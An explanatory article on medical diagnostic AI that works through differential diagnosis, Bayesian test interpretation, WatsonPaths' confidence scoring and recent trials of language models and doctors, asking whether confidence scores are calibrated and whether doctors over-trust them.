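# Medical AI that suggests diagnoses with a confidence score: its value, its calibration and the risk of over-trust

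## Diagnosis as a choice among hypotheses

Medical diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's findings (symptoms, blood results, a scan) and returns one or more possible diagnoses. Many systems also give a number or phrase for how likely each diagnosis is to be right, called its confidence. Doctors sometimes miss a condition because they don't think of it, and a list of possible diagnoses can bring it to their attention. The worry is that a wrong suggestion given with high confidence will lead a doctor to reject the right answer, which they would have reached alone. Whether the software helps more than it harms depends partly on whether its confidence scores are well calibrated (of the cases it gives 30%, about 30% should turn out true) and partly on how doctors respond to them. The starting point for both questions is how doctors reach a diagnosis without AI.

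### From a complaint to a list

*Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* describes hypothesis testing as the predominant account of how physicians reason. In this account, a physician quickly generates candidate diagnoses from little more than the main complaint, then looks for information that separates them. These hypotheses form the differential diagnosis, a list usually ordered by likelihood. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes clinicians refining this list as results come in, sometimes down to a single working diagnosis.

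*A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome* (Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient in their seventies who came to a Swedish emergency department with chest pain that had begun suddenly and spread to the back. The patient had a history of aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery.

Most chest pain is not dangerous. Chest pain accounts for more than 6.5 million emergency visits a year in the United States, and only 5.1% of those patients have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack, or the unstable angina that can precede one), according to Gulati, Levy and colleagues (2021), in the US *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain*. Under the guideline, doctors should still look first for life-threatening causes. These include acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism (a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung) and aortic dissection (a tear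 in the inner wall of the aorta that lets blood force its layers apart). *Improving the performance of a triage scale for chest pain patients* reports that among 505 emergency patients, 195 had non-specific pain, 125 had pain from muscles or bones, 85 had an acute coronary syndrome, 8 had a pulmonary embolism and 1 had an aortic dissection. A list ordered by likelihood would put dissection near the bottom, but a doctor must still consider it because it can kill.

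The patient's description of the pain helps distinguish between possible causes. Pain from a heart that isn't getting enough oxygen tends to build over several minutes, while sharp pain that worsens with each breath is less likely to come from the heart's arteries. Gulati and colleagues consider sudden, ripping pain that spreads to the back suspicious for an aortic emergency, especially if the patient's aorta is already dilated. The Swedish patient had at least some of these signs of an aortic emergency.

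Patients should have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes of arrival, but a single normal tracing doesn't rule out cardiac ischemia (a heart short of blood). *Chest Pain Evaluation*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, warns that emergency departments send home up to 6% of patients with ischemia after one normal ECG. Blood tests add troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and D-dimer, a fragment left over when the body dissolves a clot. The Swedish patient had nonspecific ECG changes, high troponin and a positive D-dimer, and the doctors' working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome. They took 19 hours to reach the correct diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes dissection.

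None of those results had ruled out an aortic syndrome. Among patients whose aortic syndrome the emergency doctors did diagnose, troponin was also high in 23 of the 70 tested. Choosing the wrong hypothesis could do more than delay treatment, because the blood-thinning drugs that help a patient with a blocked coronary artery can make a torn aorta bleed.

### The diagnosis nobody thought of

Schönbeck and colleagues reviewed 630,275 emergency visits in southern Sweden and found 98 new cases of acute aortic syndrome. Doctors initially missed 16 of them. Their working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome in 7 of the 16, and gastritis, a kidney stone, pneumonia or sepsis in others. The median time to diagnosis was 19 hours in the missed cases and 2 hours in the rest.

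In the Dutch study *Clinical recognition of acute aortic dissections*, Jansen Klomp, Brandon Bravo Bruinsma and colleagues (2016) checked whether the first differential diagnosis in the notes of 200 patients later found to have a dissection had mentioned it. Dissection was missing from the list for 62 patients (31%), more often for women and for patients without back pain. The omission also affected the choice of tests. Coronary angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries, was the first imaging test in 9% of patients when dissection was not suspected and in under 1% when it was. Among patients with the type of dissection that usually needs an operation, the median time to surgery was 10.1 hours when the list omitted dissection and 1.8 hours when it was included.

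When doctors listed dissection as a possible diagnosis, they ranked it first only 73% of the time. In the other cases they ranked it lower, but it remained a possibility that the next test could confirm. This is one reason to prefer lists over single answers, whether a doctor or an AI writes them.

Neither study shows that the omission caused deaths. In the Swedish study, 38% of the missed patients died within 90 days, compared with 18% of the others, but only 16 patients were missed, so the difference could be due to chance. In the Dutch study, the two groups survived equally well. The delay is well established, and it could plausibly cause harm because untreated dissection kills roughly 1% of patients an hour.

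Part of the explanation is that people stop looking once they have an obvious answer, which *Dissecting the Medical Student Approach to Chest Pain* counts among the most significant causes of diagnostic error. Another part is that dissection is rare. Jansen Klomp and colleagues cite a figure of about one in 980 emergency patients with chest pain. A scoring rule for the condition gives one point each for a high-risk medical history, high-risk pain and high-risk signs on examination, and recommends a CT scan of the aorta for anyone with two or more points or a positive D-dimer. Applied afterwards to the 59 Swedish patients with enough data, it would have recommended a scan for 55, including the patient in their seventies. The study applied the rule only to people who had the disease, so it does not show how many people without it would be scanned unnecessarily. A doctor who does not suspect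 a dissection also has no reason to calculate the score. Schönbeck and colleagues conclude that emergency departments need tools that predict several critical diagnoses at once.

### Probability before and after a test

A test result raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis but rarely proves it. The size of the change depends on the starting probability. If the doctor knows nothing special about the patient, the natural starting probability is the prevalence, which is the share of a group of patients who have the condition. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

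*Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments* supplies real values from 1,316 emergency patients with suspected embolism. The prevalence was 8.4% and the sensitivity 87.4%, and of the patients with a negative result 97.4% had no embolism. Together these imply a specificity of roughly 43.5%. For 1,000 such patients the arithmetic comes out like this:

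| | Embolism | No embolism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-dimer positive | 73 | 518 | 591 |
| D-dimer negative | 11 | 398 | 409 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Of the 591 patients with a positive result, 73 have an embolism, which is 12%. Of the 409 with a negative result, 11 have one, a little under 3%. So a positive D-dimer raises the probability only from 8% to 12%, while a negative one cuts it by about two thirds. Because the test is much better at making embolism unlikely than at making it likely, doctors can stop looking for one after a negative result, but they order a scan after a positive one.

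The rule behind the table is Bayes' rule. For a positive result it reads

probability after = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the probability of a true positive, and the denominator is the probability of any positive result. With the figures above, the fraction is 0.073 ÷ 0.591, or 12%.

*Utilization of CT Pulmonary Angiography in Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* found an embolism in 7.3% of the patients whose clinical probability, estimated before any test, was low, and in 42.2% of those whose probability was moderate. If 1,000 patients from the moderate group take the same D-dimer test, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it misses 53 of the 422 who have an embolism and correctly clears 251 of the others. A patient with a negative result then still has a 17% chance of a clot in the lung, and few doctors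 would send that patient home. This is why doctors usually estimate clinical probability before turning to the blood test, as *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* describes. More sensitive versions of the test, some with a median sensitivity of 99%, miss fewer clots, but the chance of a clot after a negative result still depends on the chance before the test.

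Bayes' rule divides the probability among the hypotheses on the list, in proportion to how likely each was beforehand and how well it predicts the result. A hypothesis that is not on the list is treated as having a starting probability of zero, and no test result can raise that probability. The Swedish patient's positive D-dimer was what a torn aorta would usually produce, because dissection raises D-dimer too (it was positive in 55 of the 59 aortic patients who had the test). But a doctor weighing only a heart attack against an embolism would have counted the same result towards embolism.

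### Discrimination

A D-dimer test measures the level of D-dimer in the blood, and the result is "positive" if that level exceeds a chosen cut-off. Changing the cut-off changes the test's sensitivity and specificity. In *Predictive Factors of Pulmonary Embolism in Older Patients with SARS-CoV-2*, D-dimer was above an age-adjusted cut-off in all 17 patients with an embolism, but below it in only 66 of the 288 without one. A higher cut-off would correctly rule out embolism in more patients but, if raised far enough, would miss some who have one.

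Researchers measure how well a test or model discriminates, meaning how well it gives higher scores to patients with the condition than to those without it, across all cut-offs. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For D-dimer in those older COVID-19 patients, the AUROC was about 0.80. Pairing each of the 17 patients who had an embolism with each of the 288 who did not gives 4,896 pairs, and the patient with the embolism had the higher D-dimer in about 3,900 of them. The estimate is imprecise, somewhere between 0.70 and 0.90, because so few patients had an embolism.

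AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model's developers halved every probability it produces, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient who used to get 40% would now get 20%. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that about 20% of the patients given a probability of 20% have the disease.

### Three kinds of system

A risk model estimates the probability of one condition. Its developers fit a formula to the records of past patients, using a fixed set of inputs such as age, blood pressure and troponin. A doctor enters a new patient's values and gets back, say, a 6% chance of embolism. The points rule for aortic dissection is similar but can be worked out by hand. A risk model can be very good at predicting its one condition, but someone has to decide to check for that condition, or the hospital has to run the model on every patient.

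Developers train image classifiers on scans or photographs already labelled with a diagnosis, and the software then returns a score for a new image. The score often runs from 0 to 1, but that does not make it a probability. *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board* distinguishes programs that only mark where a suspicious spot lies from programs that also assess it, for instance as benign or malignant.

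Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a differential diagnosis from an ordinary prose description of the patient. They aren't limited to a fixed list of conditions, so they come closest to the tool the Swedish researchers wanted, one that covers several diagnoses at once. They will also write a percentage beside each diagnosis if a doctor asks. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested how well o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, covered the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. Given only the triage information from 18 teaching cases, the model named a median of 92% of these diagnoses. Doctors in an earlier study of the same cases did not do significantly worse.

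### Early history

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted's 1959 paper in *Science* treated diagnosis as a problem in logic and probability, and it made difficult clinical cases the standard test for diagnostic machines. The first working programs came in the 1970s. AAPhelp, which *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates to 1971, used probabilities to diagnose acute abdominal pain at Leeds, but it did less well in other hospitals. MYCIN used about 500 rules instead. The doctor answered simple questions, and the program returned a ranked list of bacteria that might be causing an infection. INTERNIST-1, begun in Pittsburgh in 1971, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, recalls that a volunteer needed two to four weeks of full-time reading to describe a single disease, and that the knowledge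 base eventually took about 50 person-years of work. The program still could not properly represent the order in which symptoms had appeared.

DXplain, from the 1980s, is the clearest ancestor of today's list-writing systems. In *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease*, its developers at Massachusetts General Hospital describe a program that turns a set of findings into a ranked list of diagnoses, justifies each one and points out which findings would be unusual for it. Doctors did not widely adopt such programs. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found few if any with an active role as consultants, and Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, conceded that none was in widespread use. Entering cases was one obvious burden. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance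 of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested DXplain and three rivals on 105 hard cases and had to enter each case in the vocabulary supplied by each program's developer.

Language models did away with that step. Before they arrived, IBM's Watson had already paired answers with confidence scores, and *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) extended it to medical exam questions. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024 and long since overtaken, on the unedited records of 79 emergency patients in Boston. From the triage notes alone, it named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced physicians. The doctors who graded the lists of diagnoses could seldom tell which came from the model. By admission, when far more information was available, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to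 about four percentage points.

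## How machines produce a list of diagnoses, and the case for giving it to a doctor

The argument for giving doctors software that writes a differential diagnosis has four premises:

1. Doctors miss some diagnoses because they never consider them.
2. Software can write a list that contains the right diagnosis.
3. A confidence score beside each diagnosis makes the list usable.
4. A doctor who sees the list makes better decisions.

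Any one of these can fail while the others hold. An excellent list adds nothing if the doctor never reads it or had already thought of everything on it.

IBM's researchers made an early version of this argument for Watson, the question-answering system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In Scientific American's *It's Your Virtual Assistant, Doc. Who Is Watson?*, David Gondek, who led Watson's strategy team, complained that typing any three symptoms into an ordinary database brings back hundreds of possible diseases. Gondek said Watson added a statement like "I'm 95% sure or 5% sure", which the database leaves out. Herbert Chase, a professor of medicine at Columbia University who advised IBM, expected the alternatives on Watson's list to protect doctors from anchoring, or getting too attached to one diagnosis. Eric Brown, another lead researcher, stressed that Watson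 would inform decisions without making them, and that a doctor should look at the evidence behind an answer as well as the answer.

Chase and Gondek valued different parts of the output. Uhl (2011) reports in *Watson computer's ability to diagnose illness tested* that Chase wanted Watson's top five candidates and did not care which came first, because a doctor has to keep the least likely possibilities in mind too. On that view, what is on the list matters much more than the confidence scores. Gondek valued the scores because they made a long list manageable. The difference matters for a disease like aortic dissection, which belongs on the list for a patient with chest pain even when its probability is very low.

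### How WatsonPaths built its answer

Watson was good at answering questions when the answer was in a single document. That is rarely the case for questions that describe a patient, so IBM built WatsonPaths on top of Watson. Lally and colleagues began by asking experts how they solved medical exam questions. Many drew a diagram that led from the patient's findings, through their likely causes, to a conclusion, and WatsonPaths builds the same kind of diagram.

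One of their examples is a 63-year-old patient with a tremor at rest that began in the left hand two years ago, an expressionless face and difficulty walking. The exam question is which part of the nervous system is most likely affected. Answering it involves diagnosing Parkinson's disease, which isn't named in the question, and knowing that the disease damages a part of the midbrain called the substantia nigra.

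The program first extracts the findings. It parses each sentence and looks up the terms in a medical dictionary. Rules handle negation and laboratory values, so a hemoglobin of 9 g/dL becomes "low hemoglobin". A model trained on medical students' annotations then marks the findings and the details attached to them. On new cases, 71% of what it marked was correct, but it found only 65% of what the students had marked, so about a third of the relevant information was lost before the diagnostic step.

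Next the program turns the findings into smaller questions and sends them to Watson. One question for this patient is which disease causes a resting tremor, an expressionless face and difficulty walking. Watson returns Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and others, each with a confidence score. The program also works backwards from the possible answers. One candidate is the substantia nigra, so another question is which disease is most likely to affect that region, and the answer is again Parkinson's disease.

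The findings and Watson's answers become points in a graph. A link joins each finding to each disease Watson gave for it, and Watson's confidence sets the strength of the link. Another component identifies "Parkinson disease" and "Parkinson's disease" as the same disease, which connects the chain running forward from the symptoms to the chain running back from the substantia nigra.

The last step combines the confidences. By default, WatsonPaths treats each finding as an independent reason to believe a diagnosis, and uses a formula called noisy-OR. For two findings with link strengths *a* and *b*, it reads

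probability of the diagnosis = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose resting tremor points to Parkinson's disease with strength 0.8 and difficulty walking points to it with strength 0.4. The diagnosis fails only if both reasons fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the program gives the diagnosis a score of 0.88. If the diagnosis then supports another conclusion with strength 0.9, that conclusion gets 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

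Unlike Bayes' rule, this method treats how often people with a disease have a finding as if it were how likely someone with the finding is to have the disease. Lally and colleagues give the example of fever and Lyme disease. Watson may be very confident, correctly, that fever is a finding in Lyme disease, but fever has many causes and is poor evidence that a particular patient has Lyme. The noisy-OR formula also has no term for prevalence, so nothing in it lowers the confidence for a rare disease. The IBM team built a version in which belief runs from diseases to their findings, but it did not detectably improve accuracy, and they kept noisy-OR because it did at least as well as the alternatives they tried. A further layer, trained on 1,000 exam questions, then adjusted the results and made the confidences for each question's answer options add up to 100%.

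### The 500-question test

The IBM team tested WatsonPaths on 500 exam-preparation questions they had set aside, 156 of which asked for a diagnosis. The questions had about five answer options each, so guessing would score 19.8%. The team compared WatsonPaths with Watson alone and with a simple text search that counted how often each option appeared in relevant passages.

| | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, diagnosis questions | Confidence-weighted score, all questions | Confidence-weighted score, diagnosis questions |
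|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 30.6% | 41.0% | 42.9% | 52.1% |
| Watson | 42.0% | 53.8% | 59.8% | 75.3% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% | 81.8% |

Accuracy is the share of questions for which the system's top answer was right. The confidence-weighted score also rewards a system for being surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. To compute it, one sorts the *n* questions from the most confident answer to the least, and then takes

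score = (1/n) × Σ (number correct among the first i answers ÷ i), summed from i = 1 to n

When two of four answers are correct, accuracy is 50%, whichever two they are. If they are the two most confident answers, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + 2/4) ÷ 4, or 79%. If they are the two least confident, it is (0/1 + 0/2 + 1/3 + 2/4) ÷ 4, or 21%.

With 48% of answers correct, assigning confidences at random would give a score of about 48%, and a perfect ordering would give about 83%. WatsonPaths scored 67.5%, so its confidence did help show which answers to trust. But the score, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the answers. A program could give its surest answer 99% and its least sure 90%, be right half the time, and still score well. The score therefore can't show whether answers marked "95% sure", in Gondek's phrase, are right about 95% of the time.

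The test also doesn't measure whether software can come up with the right diagnosis, because the exam supplied the options. A doctor in an emergency department has no list that is certain to include the right answer. WatsonPaths was designed with a step for proposing hypotheses, but the IBM team did not need it for multiple-choice questions. Later exam results share this limit. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that Darwin, a model from the company OpenEvidence, scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. The questions differ from IBM's, but the rise from 48% still gives an idea of the progress.

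IBM sold Watson to hospitals mainly to recommend cancer treatments, and it did badly. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on one such project, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it before it entered routine care. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents describing unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm in 2022. These products recommended treatments for patients who already had a diagnosis, so we can learn little from their failure about whether lists of diagnoses help.

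### How often doctors' own lists leave out the diagnosis

The aortic dissection studies show doctors omitting a diagnosis, but they looked only at people who had that one disease. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April 2026, includes an experiment on a broader group of emergency-department patients. Two specialists in internal medicine and OpenAI's o1 each wrote up to five diagnoses per patient at three stages of the visit, and two other doctors graded the lists. The published version covers 76 patients where the preprint had 79, and its percentages differ by up to three points. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

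| | Triage | Emergency doctor's assessment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, the two physicians' lists had nothing very close to the right diagnosis for 34 and 38 of the 76 patients. By admission those numbers had fallen to 16 and 23, so much of the problem at triage was a lack of information, such as a scan that had yet to be done. The triage figures are therefore weaker support than they seem for the premise that doctors miss diagnoses they never consider.

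Lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because o1 had the same triage notes and did better. It was right for 51 patients and the better physician for 42, so for at least nine patients its list contained a diagnosis that the physician's lacked. By the time of admission, that minimum had fallen to two. The doctors were also working only from records, and might have done better if they had been able to see and question the patients. The premise still holds, but for fewer patients than the 45–50% at triage suggests, and mostly early in a visit.

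### Whether the software's list contains it

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each using probabilities that it computes from all the text so far. It has no graph of findings and diseases like the one in WatsonPaths. The o1 models write out long reasoning before the answer. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the text of each case, asked for a differential diagnosis, and then asked which tests it would order next. The model writes the list of diagnoses as text, and if a doctor asks for percentages, it writes those in the same way.

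Their largest set of cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes conferences where a doctor reasons aloud through a difficult case before hearing the answer. On 143 of these cases, from 2021 to 2024, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. The first figure rose to 97.9% when graders also counted lists with a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis. On 101 of the cases, the model was more accurate than a group of physicians, both in its first answer and in its first ten.

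The model was trained on much of the internet, so its training data might have included the published answers. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing cases published before and after the training data ended. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Memorization might have helped a little, but it can't account for most of the result.

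Journals publish these cases because they are difficult and instructive, so the emergency patients are a better guide to ordinary practice. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes one of these patients, who had a pulmonary embolism, improved, and then got worse. The doctors suspected the medication was failing. The model suggested that the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, might explain the decline, and it was right. The case for giving doctors the list is that it can offer a hypothesis like this one, which fit the records and which the treating team was not pursuing.

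The advantage has limits. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the emergency lists, so the gap of under three points between o1 and the better physician at admission means little. o1-preview did not do significantly better than doctors, or even the older GPT-4, on the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. The cases were also presented only as text, so they left out what a doctor in the room would have seen, such as how distressed the patient was.

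Models have improved since. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. The system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

One study seems to point the other way. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models, including o1, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions first about the differential diagnosis, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Rao and colleagues concluded that language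 models settle too early on a single answer, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

Much of the 80% failure rate comes from how the answers were marked. A model passed a question only if its answer included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question had eight options and a model judged each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eight right only 17% of the time. A final diagnosis is usually one answer, so it is much easier to get completely right. The models were still weaker on differential questions, but by much less than the failure rate suggests. On the study's measure of average accuracy, which seems to give credit for partly correct answers, they scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions.

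The marking also treats two faults as the same. A model fails if it leaves out the dangerous diagnosis, and it also fails if it lists everything correctly but adds one condition rejected in the manual. Only the first fault would defeat the purpose of the list. The failure rate therefore doesn't establish that models settle on one answer too early, since listing too much also counts as failure. It also doesn't establish that doctors do better, because no doctors took the test. The researchers also switched off the optional reasoning settings, which probably lowered some scores.

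Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the list contained the right diagnosis, and the argument depends on this. By that standard the premise holds for o1, and presumably for the stronger models that followed it. Rao and colleagues add a warning about the rest of the list. A doctor will also have to deal with the wrong entries, and there is little evidence that models choose those well.

### Where the confidence score comes in

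In about 26% of the *New England Journal* cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not in first place. A doctor who reads only the top line would gain nothing in those cases, but investigating every diagnosis on the list would mean ordering many unnecessary tests, some of which carry risks. A confidence score is meant to help the doctor decide where to start and how far down the list to go.

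A doctor can weigh a 5% chance of a torn aorta against the cost and radiation of a scan only if the true chance for patients like this one is close to 5%. The tests of lists by Brodeur and Rao and their colleagues do not show whether such numbers are accurate, because they graded which diagnoses appeared, and a list can contain the right diagnosis with a badly wrong number beside it.

### Whether doctors decide better with the list

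*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of GPT-4 run in late 2023, when it was among the best models available. Fifty general physicians worked through up to six difficult cases each. Half could use GPT-4, and the rest had only conventional resources. The cases came from the 1994 comparison of DXplain and its rivals and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorized the answers.

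The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. These scores measure diagnostic reasoning as a whole, not the share of cases diagnosed correctly, and they are rough because there were only six cases. Brodeur and colleagues later ran o1-preview on the same cases and estimated that it scored about 20 points higher than doctors without GPT-4, with a plausible range from just below zero to 41.

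Even so, the trial is a problem for the argument, because GPT-4 was good at these cases and doctors who could consult it gained almost nothing. The reason is less clear. The trial gave doctors access to a chatbot, not a finished list of diagnoses. A doctor using a chatbot might type in only part of the case, ask a question too narrow to produce a full differential, or read the right answer and reject it. Software that reads the patient's record and writes the list without being asked could solve the first two problems, but not the third.

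Doctors can benefit from the same model on other tasks. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about treatment and testing for five cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, against 34% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, so the doctors who used it did about as well as the model. Oddly, doctors in the diagnosis trial hardly moved towards GPT-4's score, even though its advantage over them was larger there. One possible reason, which neither trial tested, is that doctors arrive at a diagnosis quickly and then defend it, whereas a question about treatment leaves more room to add a point they had forgotten.

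The 2026 ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that is certified as a medical device in Europe and can already be sold to doctors there. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Each physician received three published cases of rare rheumatic diseases (Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever), wrote up to three diagnoses per case, and gave each diagnosis a probability. Half then used Prof. Valmed, and half used whatever they would normally consult.

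MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) gives the main results:

| | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the three | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with Prof. Valmed | 33.3% | 49.2% | 94 seconds |
| Doctors with usual resources | 35.0% | 39.2% | 206 seconds |
| Prof. Valmed alone | 33.3% | 47.6% | not given |

The software saved nearly two minutes a case, more than halving the time, but did not make the first diagnosis more accurate. The time saved is a good reason to buy the product, but it is a different reason from the one in the four premises.

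Before consulting anything, the doctors assigned to use the Prof. Valmed software got 22.2% of their first diagnoses right, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). With the software they reached 33.3%. The control group, which used ordinary searches, rose from 23.3% to 35.0%. Without that comparison, the software would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 points.

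ALLIANCE and the GPT-4 trial cast doubt on different parts of the argument. GPT-4 could have helped doctors a good deal, but they did not make use of that help. Prof. Valmed, the product tested in ALLIANCE, included the right diagnosis among its three suggestions less than half the time, so even a doctor who used it perfectly could not have gained much. Doctors using it did about as well as it did alone, which fits the trial's exploratory finding that many relied on it too heavily. Following a machine's advice when one's own information should lead one to reject it is called automation bias. ALLIANCE is therefore stronger evidence against the premise that software can write a good list, at least for this product and these three diseases, than against the premise that a good list would help.

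One result in the table does fit the argument. Doctors with the software were ten percentage points more likely to have the right diagnosis among their three diagnoses. If the software brings forgotten diseases to mind, the benefit should appear there first. But with 82 doctors and three cases, a difference that size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.291).

The doctors' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Before using Prof. Valmed, they gave their diagnoses an average confidence of 39% and were right 22% of the time. Afterwards they gave 57% and were right 33% of the time, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 percentage points to 24. The control group showed the same pattern, so looking things up in general may be the cause. But a doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order the test that would correct it, whereas the case for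 giving doctors the list depends on it prompting them to reconsider.

People with less experience may gain more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial led from the same university in Marburg, did find a benefit for medical students. That makes sense if the software mainly supplies knowledge, since students know less than specialists. In that case, a result from students is a poor guide to how much a specialist would gain.

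All of these trials used written cases. A Swiss trial tested a computerized diagnostic support system with real emergency patients, and doctors used it during some periods and worked without it during others. The system did not prevent misdiagnoses. Professor Hautz, who led the study, concluded in the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses* that the AI then available "will not solve the problem of misdiagnosis". Stronger models have appeared since, and their lists are probably better. The GPT-4 trial gives reason to doubt that better lists alone will be enough, because its doctors already had access to a model that outscored them by a wide margin.

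## What a confidence number means and what a doctor can do with it

In 2011, IBM demonstrated Watson to the Associated Press on a fictional patient with an eye problem. The demonstrators gradually revealed clues, including blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut. *'Jeopardy!'-winning computer delving into medicine* (Fitzgerald, 2011) reports that Watson's top diagnosis changed from uveitis (inflammation inside the eye) to Behçet's disease (a rare inflammation of the blood vessels) and then to Lyme disease (a tick-borne infection named after a town in Connecticut). Watson gave Lyme disease a confidence of 73%.

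People use the word "confidence" for at least four things:

- the probability that the patient has a particular condition
- the probability that the system's top answer is right
- a score that only puts answers or patients in order
- how much evidence there is behind a probability

### What Watson's 73% was

IBM's published account of the quiz-show version suggests an answer. According to Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, hundreds of algorithms examined the evidence for each candidate answer. Watson multiplied each result by a weight and added them up to get a total, *E*. It had learned the weights from 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues with known right and wrong answers. A standard formula then turned the total into a confidence:

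confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−E))

A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 1 gives 73%. IBM interpreted the result as the probability that the answer was correct, and Watson also used it to rank candidate answers. The number did not show how much evidence the probability was based on.

A probability describes a group, and Watson's confidence described a group of quiz questions. Even for the later medical version, Lally and colleagues trained the confidence model on 1,039 questions from a doctors' quiz competition. A patient's risk under a model describes a group of people. It is the share with the condition among those who have the same values for everything the model takes into account, as Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. Nosowitz, in *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions*, took Watson's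 confidence to be the "percent likeliness" of each diagnosis. The two are easy to confuse because "Lyme disease" is the right answer only if the patient has Lyme disease.

Watson could have been right on 73% of quiz questions like this one while far fewer than 73% of real patients with the same findings had Lyme disease. A quiz writer mentions Connecticut because it points to Lyme disease. But nearly every patient in a Connecticut clinic lives in the state, so a doctor can infer from the address only that the disease is more common there than in most of the country. Herbert Chase, the Columbia professor advising IBM, also remarked at the demonstration that eye problems are uncommon in Lyme disease.

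A doctor also learns little about the rest of the list from the probability that the top answer is right. If that probability is 73%, the other 27% could belong almost entirely to one other disease, such as Behçet's, or be spread over twenty conditions.

IBM's researchers ran into the same ambiguity when WatsonPaths used Watson's confidences as the strengths of its links. Lally and colleagues acknowledged that Watson had been trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, not to measure how strongly a finding indicates a disease. The simple text search they used for comparison shows how little a percentage can mean. It based confidence only on how often each answer appeared in the retrieved passages, so an answer that appeared four times got 80% if the only other answer appeared once.

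### Two patients at 50%

Suppose a risk model gives patients A and B the same 50% chance of a disease. The developers had records of 10,000 people like patient A, and 5,000 of them had the disease. They had records of only four people like patient B, and two had it. A 95% interval, the range of probabilities reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 49% to 51% for patient A and from about 7% to 93% for patient B.

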